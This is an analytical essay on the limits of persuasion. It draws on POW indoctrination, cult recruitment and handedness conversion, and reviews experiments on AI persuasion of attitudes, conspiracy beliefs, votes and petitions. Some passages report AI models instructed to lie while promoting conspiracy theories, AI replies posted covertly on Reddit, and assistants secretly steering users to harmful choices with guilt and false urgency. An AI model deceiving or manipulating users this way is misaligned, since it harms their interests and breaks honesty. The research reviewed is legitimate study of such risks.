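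In deep canvassing, a slower and more personal method, a canvasser asks for the voter's view, listens without judging, and invites them to talk about a time when others treated them badly for being different. Broockman and Kalla tested it with 501 voters in Miami in 2015, using conversations of about ten minutes about transgender people. Voters' warmth towards transgender people rose by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect was still there three months later. In later experiments on immigration, the effect lasted at least four months but was small, at about 0.08 standard deviations. Conversations that used arguments without exchanging personal stories had no effect.

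These results are better than those of conversion therapy, but the canvassers were trying to change warmth towards a group, which is an attitude rather than a deeply rooted disposition. Many of the voters in Miami had probably given transgender people little thought, and the canvassers appealed to sympathies the voters already had.

An AI can try to attach a new attitude to values that people already hold. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,877 Americans either to a short conversation about transgender rights with OpenAI's GPT-4o or to no conversation. A questionnaire identified which moral concerns mattered most to each person, and the model framed its case to suit them. People who cared about fairness heard about unequal treatment at work, and people who cared about purity heard that religious traditions teach the dignity of every human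 being.

Right after the conversation, participants were about 4 points warmer towards transgender people than the control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. A week later the difference was under 2 points and could have been due to chance. The increase in their willingness to sign petitions or speak up fell from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations. Agreement with statements about transgender rights was 0.09 standard deviations higher both times, but more than half the participants had dropped out by the second measurement, so the later figure is too uncertain to show that the effect lasted.

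The control group had no conversation, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Conversations that matched a person's values more closely were associated with larger immediate effects, but nobody received an unmatched version for comparison. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-4o was more persuasive than a good canvasser, at least in a single conversation of about six exchanges. Larger experiments have tested AI persuasion on ordinary policy questions, where values are less directly at stake.

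### How a society changes when its members seldom do

In 1972, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society can change this much without anyone changing their mind if older people die and young people with different views take their place. Sociologists call this generational or cohort replacement.

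American opinion on same-sex marriage changed too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Gallup polls found 27 per cent of Americans in favour in 1996 and 60 per cent in 2015. Adults under 37 in 2015 had been too young for the earlier poll, and they made up about a third of the adult population. If three quarters of them were in favour, they accounted for 25 of the 60 points. The other 35 points came from older adults, just over half of whom must have been in favour.

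Perhaps a quarter of the adults of 1996 had died by 2015. Even if all of them had been opponents, support among the survivors would have been only 36 per cent in 1996. Leaving migration aside, support among people who were adults in both years therefore rose by at least 16 points, and about one in six of them must have changed their minds.

Kiley and Vaisey also found updating on all six of their questions about gay rights, and more on gay marriage than on nearly any other political issue. Gay marriage was constantly in the news between 2006 and 2014, and Democratic leaders including Barack Obama came out in favour of it, followed by some Republicans. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on that question and attribute most of the change to replacement.

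People can change their minds about gay marriage without adopting a new basic value. Someone who has always valued family and commitment can come to see a gay couple's wedding as an example of both. Those trying to change opinion across a whole country can therefore appeal to values people already hold, and signals from leaders and news media seem to matter more than any single conversation.

Influence that continues for decades can also reach people before their views settle, so it wouldn't have to overcome the resistance of a 50-year-old. But the twin studies suggest that the effects of early influence don't always last, since much of a family's effect on a teenager's religiousness wears off by 30. Influence from people of the same age may last longer. In the German study, the environment that only twins share, which probably includes their friends and each other, mattered more for authoritarianism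 in their twenties than at 15.

An AI that millions of young people talked to every day might have that kind of influence, especially if it affected which friends they made and which groups they joined. Changing a country this way would take a long time, because only about a third of the adult population is new after 20 years. The method could slowly shape what people want, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who needs results soon.

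## Coercion and indoctrination: prisoners, religious recruits and left-handed pupils

Persuaders who control people's surroundings can get most of them to say or do things they would normally refuse. They are much less successful at changing people's beliefs, and the new beliefs often fade once people leave those surroundings. Some of these persuaders could also lock people up, starve them or reward them with food, which goes far beyond persuasion.

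Compliance, professed belief and lasting conviction are different. A prisoner who signs a peace petition to get tobacco is complying. If he tells the other prisoners that the petition is right, he is professing a belief, which he may or may not hold. If he still agrees with it ten years later, back at home, he has a lasting conviction.

### American prisoners in Korea

During the Korean War (1950–1953), Chinese and North Korean forces captured 7,190 Americans, according to *POW* (1955), an official American inquiry by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War. In captivity, 2,730 of them died. The survivors had good reason to want more food and better treatment.

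The camp authorities usually separated officers from their men, removed anyone who became a leader, and put cooperative prisoners in charge. They made prisoners read Marxist literature, attend lectures and join debates, often against instructors who knew more about American history than they did. They also had prisoners write their life stories in increasing detail, and treated any discrepancy as a lie. "Progressives", who cooperated, might get tobacco, mail and better food. "Reactionaries" risked being sent to a punishment camp called "The Caves", where they slept without blankets and guards threw their food at them. The committee found no use of drugs, but withholding food or sleep worked just as well.

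The number of collaborators depends on what counts as collaboration. Nearly all the prisoners told interrogators more than their name, rank, number and date of birth, and many signed or wrote something. The American armed services questioned the conduct of 565 of the 4,428 men who came home from Korea. They cleared 373 of these men or dropped their cases, leaving 192 suspected of serious offences, or about one in 23 of those who returned. An army research team led by Julius Segal classified 15 per cent of 3,323 returning soldiers as collaborators, 5 per cent as resisters and the rest as somewhere in between. The sociologist Albert Biderman later argued that officials had grossly exaggerated the collaboration. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, he thought the prisoners had behaved as well as those in any other war.

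Few of the collaborators had changed their minds about communism. The committee thought the percentage of sincere converts was "infinitesimal". The captors had mostly won the collaborators' cooperation by promising rewards. Segal's team found that 92 per cent of the collaborators had responded to such promises, compared with 10 per cent of the resisters. More than three quarters of the collaborators had faced little or no physical abuse or threat of it.

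Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners, came to a similar conclusion. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) describes the indoctrination as not very effective but the social control as highly effective. The camps broke up friendships and the chain of command, so men had nobody to support them if they refused to cooperate.

### Prisoners who refused to go home

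At the end of the Korean War, prisoners on both sides could refuse to return to their own country. A United Nations report says that 23 Americans, one Briton and 335 South Koreans initially refused, as did about 14,700 Chinese and 7,900 North Koreans held by the other side. Two of the Americans soon changed their minds. Judging how common refusal was also requires the number of prisoners who could have refused. Hansard (1955), the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that 978 British prisoners came home. The shares below for the Chinese and North Koreans come from the historian Monica Kim, as reported in Asian Review of Books' *The Interrogation Rooms of the Korean War*.

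| Prisoners | Held by | Refused to return | Share of those with the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | China and North Korea | 21 | 0.5% |
| British | China and North Korea | 1 | 0.1% |
| South Korean | China and North Korea | about 335 | about 4% |
| North Korean | United Nations forces | about 7,900 | 9% |
| Chinese | United Nations forces | about 14,700 | 69% |

The number of prisoners who refused to go home is a poor measure of indoctrination, because a man might refuse out of old loyalty, fear or a new conviction. Far more refused in the United Nations camps than in the communist ones, but many of the Chinese prisoners had fought for the Nationalists before the communists won the civil war, and Taiwan, where the Nationalists still ruled, was willing to take them. They also faced pressure in the camps. *The exchange of prisoners of war as a site of ideological confrontation* describes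 propaganda and manipulation on both sides, and in some United Nations compounds anti-communist prisoners attacked men who wanted to go home.

The motives of the 21 Americans are just as hard to establish. The committee thought that few were sincere converts and that some feared reprisals at home, since several had been accused of informing on other prisoners. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed because of racial discrimination in the United States, which he had known about long before any communist instructor mentioned it.

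Ten of the 21 had returned to the United States by the end of 1958, and at least five more followed later. One of the ten, Richard Gordon, reportedly still supported communism after his return. James Veneris stayed in China and remained a committed communist. Some of the men who went home in 1953 may also have been secret converts, since American soldiers then had good reason to hide communist sympathies. Even so, the known converts are a tiny fraction of the more than 4,400 Americans who survived the camps.

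### Civilians in Chinese prisons

China put some Western civilians under much more intense pressure. It arrested missionaries, students, doctors and businessmen, and held many for three to five years. Some praised their captors on release and insisted that they had been spies, although there was no evidence of it. Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 former prisoners, choosing people who had undergone the full treatment and had either given in or held out.

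A typical prisoner shared a crowded cell with Chinese prisoners who were also supposed to reform. They questioned him for hours, screamed at him, and sometimes kicked him or spat on him. If he used someone else's soap or took up too much room while asleep, they treated it as proof of selfishness and bourgeois morality. Guards put handcuffs and ankle chains on prisoners who refused to confess.

Confessing could weaken a prisoner further. One man invented an organisation and confessed to having worked for it, because he thought this would get him released. It didn't, and he began to despise himself for lying and giving in, which made it harder to resist the next demand. Another man gradually accepted his cellmates' definition of espionage and came to believe that he was guilty of it. He then read that the American authorities had sent some returning prisoners of war to a mental hospital. He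 still believed he was guilty, but he feared the same treatment and rewrote his confession to make it look harmless to Americans.

Almost everyone released from China had made some kind of confession. Many had never believed what they confessed, and some came home more hostile to communism than before. A small number had adopted communist views that did not fit their other beliefs. They repeated stock phrases about imperialists and warmongers, then began to reconsider within a few weeks to a year. Even fewer changed in lasting ways. They worried about being snobbish, rejected ambition and money, and criticised American capitalism, but even they had not transferred their basic loyalty to the communists. Schein and colleagues offer these conclusions as hypotheses, since they could not tell from 15 hand-picked people how common each outcome was.

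The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals, and found that all 40 had confessed. One priest had promised himself he would never confess, but gave in after two weeks. The Chinese intellectuals had to denounce their fathers, a shocking act in a culture that so valued respect for parents. But they were young and already rebelling against tradition, so part of the message suited them.

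Lifton interviewed these Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong after they had left communist China. People the programme had thoroughly convinced would have had less reason to leave, so the interviews may understate its success. Schein and colleagues thought there was ample evidence that it had worked on parts of the Chinese population. Those people also stayed in a society that rewarded the new views and punished the old ones, while a released missionary went home to friends and newspapers that contradicted nearly everything he had heard in prison.

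Researchers still disagreed about how far a prisoner could come to believe something against his will. The CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion*, which discusses two books on the Chinese programme, describes some form of confession as very hard to avoid in the programme's prisons but does not settle how far prisoners could come to believe what they were told.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

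The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe Chinese indoctrination. By the 1970s, worried parents were using it to explain why their children had joined new religious movements, especially the Unification Church, whose members outsiders call Moonies.

The church's recruiters did pressure people, inviting them to residential workshops, never leaving them alone and constantly complimenting them. Leaving could be difficult. A student at one American workshop asked to go home after seven days, but the leaders never called the taxi they had promised. When the student called one, a backpack went missing and turned up only after a threat to sue.

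In the 1980s the psychologist Margaret Singer led an American Psychological Association task force on such methods. Its report described them as a form of brainwashing. An association board rejected the report in 1987 for lack of scientific rigour, but said it did not have enough information to take a position of its own.

The best evidence on recruitment comes from the British sociologist Eileen Barker (2011). She describes taking about two years to get access on acceptable terms, with independent funding and a complete list of British members. She interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more, gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

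Barker's study followed about 1,000 people who attended a workshop in 1979. According to The Spectator (1984), about 10 per cent of those who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. The magazine concluded that the recruiting methods "work a bit, but not very well".

Critics of the church thought 4 per cent was remarkably high. They pointed out that only about 1 per cent of people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves, and those people then went back to their jobs and families. The objection is reasonable, because full-time membership is a huge commitment for even a few people to make after one weekend. But people who agree to spend a weekend at a religious workshop are probably already more interested than the average person at a rally.

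The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki shifted the debate from how groups recruit people to how they keep them. A member who has given up a job, friends and savings may find it very hard to leave, even if nobody manipulated them into joining. The number of recruits who left is better evidence of whether this happens than the number of guests who never joined, which can't settle the question. It suggests that the church had a fairly weak hold on new members, but it is less informative about people who had been members for ten years.

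Self-selection could account for much of the recruitment. Suppose that 4 out of every 100 guests already wanted a strict communal life with a religious purpose. A workshop could produce the same 4 per cent just by showing these people where to find such a life, without changing anyone's desires. It could also do so by giving four people a desire they had never had. To tell which happened, researchers would have to assign people at random to attend or stay away, and would also need to know what the recruits had wanted beforehand. Comparing members with outsiders isn't enough, because people who join may differ in ways that no questionnaire covers.

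### Left-handed pupils

For much of the twentieth century, schools in many countries made left-handed children write with their right hand. Teachers began when the children were very young, had years to enforce the rule, and could punish those who disobeyed. Many of the children did switch to writing with their right hand.

*Handwriting kinematics during learning to write with the dominant left hand* compared left-handed adults who had switched to writing with their right hand in childhood with left-handers who had never switched. Those who had switched wrote as quickly with their right hand as the others did with their left, though their movements were somewhat less automatic. They could also learn to write with their left hand as adults without making their right-handed writing worse.

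Many left-handers who switched to writing with their right hand still throw a ball or brush their teeth with their left, since teachers cared mainly about writing. Brain scans also show traces of the original preference. In 2002, Siebner and colleagues found that natural right-handers relied mainly on the left side of the brain when writing, while converted left-handers also used the right side considerably, decades after switching.

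Changing someone's overall handedness seems much harder than teaching them to write with the other hand. *Changing handedness after nerve reconstruction in brachial plexus birth palsy* reports on patients whose right arm had nerve damage from birth. After surgery, eight of them trained to become right-handed, but none completed the switch. Healthy pupils might have done better, since these patients' right arms had always been weak.

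### What pressure can achieve without conversion

Captors can get a false confession without changing the prisoner's beliefs. In Korea, they put 78 Americans under various forms of duress to make them confess to germ warfare, and 38 signed. China and North Korea could use the false confessions as propaganda. In *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, Wolff and Hinkle describe other prisoners of communist governments who made plainly untrue confessions despite being intelligent, capable people with strong characters and every reason to oppose their captors.

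People can also do serious harm to others without a change in their underlying dispositions. Some prisoners in Korea informed on men who were planning to escape, and guards punished those men, sometimes by confining them in a hole in the ground. Segal's team found no significant differences between collaborators and resisters in age, education, religion or military experience. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War reported no evidence of coercion in any of the cases that went to court-martial, so in the worst cases the prisoners may have acted mainly for favours.

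Threats and isolation may have played a larger part in the case of Patricia Hearst, an American heiress kidnapped in February 1974 by a small revolutionary group, the Symbionese Liberation Army. Ten weeks later she helped her captors rob a bank at gunpoint. A jury rejected her lawyers' argument that she had been brainwashed. She later renounced the group and returned to a conventional life. It is still unclear whether she believed in the group's cause at the time or was mainly afraid, but either would have been enough to make her take part in the robbery.

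## How far conversation with AI changes beliefs and attitudes

Current AI systems change people's views on policy more than expert human persuaders do, at least in text conversations between strangers. They do this without a captor's control over food, sleep or company, and the people talking to them can leave. Most of the change in views disappears within a year. The main experiments have targeted beliefs, attitudes and small decisions about money, and none measured a disposition.

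### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a partner who was trying to persuade them to take a particular side. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

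Participants answered three questions about the policy before and after each conversation, and the average of their answers gave an attitude score from 0 to 100. A move from 40 to 50 is 10 percentage points (pp). People's answers can shift a little just because they answer the same questions twice, so the researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

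The human persuaders in the first experiment were ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could choose their issues, do research and practise in advance, and win £1,000 bonuses. For the second experiment, debaters trained with a tool that let them face the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

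AI moved attitudes by 13.9 percentage points (pp) more than the control chat did. It moved them 5.9 pp more than the canvassers did and 6.0 pp more than the debaters did, though its lead over the debaters fell to 4.1 pp after they were coached. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, but an analysis without that adjustment also found no one convincingly better than AI.

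Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the group. Many of these changes may have been small, since someone can go from opposing a policy to supporting it by moving from 45 to 55.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about something neutral. The researchers had told Claude to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation achieves. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, talking with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by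 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking with Claude than after talking with a canvasser, and donors gave larger amounts.

The amount at stake was tiny, and it came from a bonus that participants had only just received. In its real campaigns for Save the Children, AppcoUK had collected an average of about £36.50 per donor. AI was three times as good at raising pennies, but that doesn't show it would be three times as good at getting people to commit to a monthly payment.

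The experiments also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage in some ways. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and text chat gives little scope for whatever a canvasser achieves in person. They were strangers to the participants, while much everyday persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople. The results fit Linch's view that AI is better than the typical professional in laboratory conversations, but they can't show that it is better than the most persuasive humans.

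### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

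The donation effect didn't last either. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Those who had talked with AI or with a canvasser no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

The researchers measured the 48 per cent of opponents who ended up in support straight after the conversation, before the effect faded. If these people's views slipped back by the average amount, many of them will since have returned to opposing the policy. That would fit Kiley and Vaisey's finding that few changes of mind in survey answers lasted.

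But a small effect remained, and AI was still 1.5 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders. This makes it unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

We can't tell from a single follow-up, which the researchers hadn't registered in advance, whether the change faded within days or over many months. In earlier experiments, reported in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and others found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o on political attitudes remained after a month. The added warmth in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment more than halved within a week, while the effect of deep canvassing in Miami lasted at least three months.

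Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't test repeated AI conversations on the same subject. These might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might tire of them. The effects of advertising also fade, so advertisers repeat their advertisements.

### Why AI was more persuasive

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems wait as long as the debaters had and write messages of similar length. These systems' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.7 to 1.6.

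The researchers think the extra words mattered because they contained more factual claims. They used an automated system to count checkable statements, such as a figure for the cost of a policy. AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. The pattern was just as strong among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

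The number of accurate claims was a worse guide to persuasion than the total number of claims, accounting for 75 per cent of the differences, probably because participants couldn't tell which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, so counting only the accurate claims leaves out part of what persuaded people.

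This part of the evidence is mostly correlational. Slowing the AI down also changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and thought they had learned less, by about 12 points each, but they also found the AI somewhat less enjoyable and less understanding. If the number of claims does matter, it is unclear why. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

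The 2025 *Science* experiments tested 19 models and compared eight strategies for changing political attitudes. The most effective was telling the model to provide information, which moved people 2.26 percentage points (pp) further than simply telling it to persuade. When Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to four newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it made little difference on average, and it made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, cutting its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 pp. Telling a model to be informative therefore doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. The number of claims a model makes could still matter, because the study only compared instructions.

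If AI persuades through information, its advantage should be largest where people's views depend on factual beliefs. Someone's opinion of a higher minimum wage, for example, depends partly on whether they expect it to eliminate jobs, and an AI can supply many claims about that. But it is hard to think of a claim that would change whom a man is attracted to. Many clients of conversion therapy already agreed with their counsellors that they ought to change, yet their attraction stayed much the same.

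### Belief in conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs, such as a need for certainty or control, and that facts would therefore do little to weaken belief in them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this by asking Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, read the description and argued against the theory in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. A control group talked with it about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

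Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first of two experiments, 27 per cent of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. So most people still believed their theory but were less sure of it. The average had not moved back ten days or two months later.

One advantage of conversation is that the AI can answer each person's own reasons. Research published by ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, shows how much these reasons vary. It included 112 people who discussed the Great Replacement, a theory that a hidden elite is deliberately replacing white populations. Of the 35 claims they made most often, only one came from more than twenty people. A leaflet rebutting the official version of the theory would have missed most of what they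 found convincing.

By June 2026, *Science* had issued a notice about errors in the conspiracy study, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis had applied the rules for excluding participants differently, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected files that September, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of believers in the main analyses fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the dialogues still reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the reduction still lasted for two months. The more detailed figures, such as the 27 per cent, come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

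Other experiments have also found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the effect with students in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Just the facts* describes a further experiment with 1,297 people, in which the effect persisted in most of eight variations of the conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think the AI is a human, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the AI's reputation for knowing everything.

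AI can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss a theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure whether it was true. The researchers told the models to argue either for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. On average, belief moved substantially toward the side the model argued, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants trusted AI more after it argued for the theory than after it argued against it.

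A later correction reversed the false beliefs, though. Telling the models to say only accurate things made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Because the participants had been undecided, the experiments don't show whether an AI could convince someone who firmly rejected a theory.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs seems to have held up better after two months than the effect on policy attitudes did after ten, but the different follow-up times may explain the gap. Nobody measured the conspiracy beliefs after ten months, and they might have returned by then. Changes to the two kinds of belief could also differ in how long they last. A person who learns that a piece of evidence was fake can remember that for a long time, while news reports and arguments with friends keep putting pressure on a view about taxes.

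### Voters and Reddit users

Elections are a harder test than most policy questions, because many voters have already chosen a side. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had AI argue for one of the leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and measured the change in people's support for the candidates. In the 2024 US presidential election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 pp towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 pp towards him. In Canada and Poland the effect on opposing voters was around 10 pp. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, which left an AI with little to add.

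Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of campaign advertisements in older studies. Chen and colleagues thought this comparison unreliable because the participants and settings differed, so they tested both in one experiment. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 pp and the chatbot by 20.3 pp. The advertisement therefore had about two-thirds of the chatbot's effect in a minute or less, and a campaign would find it much easier to get voters to watch it than to have a seven-turn conversation.

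These participants were all taking part in surveys. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes an attempt by researchers at the University of Zurich to test AI persuasion outside a survey, on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted replies written by AI, and none of the forum's users said they suspected this.

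Replies from standard language models that saw only the post earned a delta 17 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained on comments that had earned deltas and 3 per cent for people. This comparison favours the AI, because a language model had chosen the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones. But the standard models also did better than 96 per cent of the forum's most successful human persuaders. The analysis excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts the researchers had replied to, because those posts later disappeared from the forum. The remaining posters had also asked for counterarguments, and a delta doesn't show how much a view changed or whether the change lasted.

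The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. The posters hadn't agreed to take part and thought they were arguing with another person, and the researchers planned to tell the forum only once the experiment was over. The university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher checked every reply before it was posted, but neither is a substitute for consent. For one group, the researchers also had a language model guess each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, so that another model could use this information to argue against their opinion. This raised the success rate only from 17 to 18 per cent.

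### Strong convictions and dispositions

The studies had quite different targets, and a success with one kind says little about the others.

| Study | What researchers tried to change | Kind of target | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first three experiments | Views on ten British policies | Attitude | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fourth experiment | Giving to a charity | Behaviour | Share of a £1 bonus |
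| Costello and colleagues (2024) | A conspiracy theory the person believed | Belief | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Costello and colleagues (2026) | A conspiracy theory the person was unsure about | Belief | Rating of belief |
| Lin and colleagues | Support for election candidates | Attitude | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | Views on immigration and the minimum wage | Attitude | Share in support |
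| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Any opinion the person had posted | Belief or attitude | Award of a delta |

The closest evidence about a disposition is a secondary result from the 2024 conspiracy study. In the first experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, most of which the AI had never mentioned. Their average belief in these fell by about 3 points and was still about 2.5 points lower two months later. If some people have a lasting tendency to suspect secret plots, the conversations may have weakened it slightly. But the measure is an average of particular beliefs, which could fall without any change in that tendency, because anyone who has just learned that one theory was wrong has good reason to doubt others like it.

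People who were very sure of a belief could still be persuaded by AI. In the conspiracy study, the effect did not simply shrink as people's initial confidence rose. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), AI challenged 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Belief fell most among those who had believed most strongly, though they also had the most room to change. Appealing to participants' values worked no better than giving them information. In the policy experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people who began fairly hostile to the position and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable, although people who already agree have less room to move.

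Conversations with AI seem to change a belief less when it matters more to the person. Among people who rated their conspiracy theory as extremely important to their view of the world, the conversations lowered belief by about 6 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for participants overall. The uncertainty range for this group runs from almost zero to 11 points, so the effect on them may have been very small or nearly as large as the effect on participants overall.

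*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on a new analysis of the study's transcripts to examine how such people argued back. The analysis found that resistance was central to the conversations of those most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the AI as gullible. One participant told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another was less willing than the AI to accept official government sources as proof of openness.

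More facts from the same sources would probably not have persuaded these people, because they doubted the source. Consistent with this, Costello and colleagues had found that people with more trust in AI and in institutions changed their minds more. A persuader would first have to win the trust of someone who distrusts it, and an eight-minute conversation leaves little time for that.

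## How far AI moves people to act or become attached

Conversations with AI can steer people towards bad choices, get them to sign petitions and leave them missing a chatbot they have used for a month. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that paid people to talk to the AI. Outside experiments, campaigns have to win voters' attention first, and AI persuasion has had much less visible effect.

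### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions to make. Some chose between products, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as making an excessive purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again.

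One assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. A third had similar instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics, including charm, guilt and false urgency. The table gives the share of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Decision | Switched to | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
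|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | A harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial | The best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | A harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional | The best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives 35.8 per cent for the first figure in the table, but the gap is large with either number. The tactics made little difference to people's choices, though they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In financial decisions, 29 per cent of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant used tactics, compared with 13 per cent when it only had a hidden aim. Even so, more than three quarters of those who talked to either manipulative assistant found it helpful.

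No real money was at stake, and participants couldn't ask a friend or take a night to decide. The experiment also didn't test whether their underlying wants had changed. Someone who wants a reliable phone still wants one after picking a bad phone because an assistant praised it.

### Getting supporters to act

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude succeeded in raising pennies for charity, which suggested that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes, either about a petition or about something neutral. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address,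 and agree to receive updates.

Talking with an AI about a petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI had less success with a more tedious task, in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with the AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, and even this effect depended partly on a single petition.

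The conversations that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight strategies compared in the second experiment. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get a signature. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. With so few conditions, and such similar effects on signing, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

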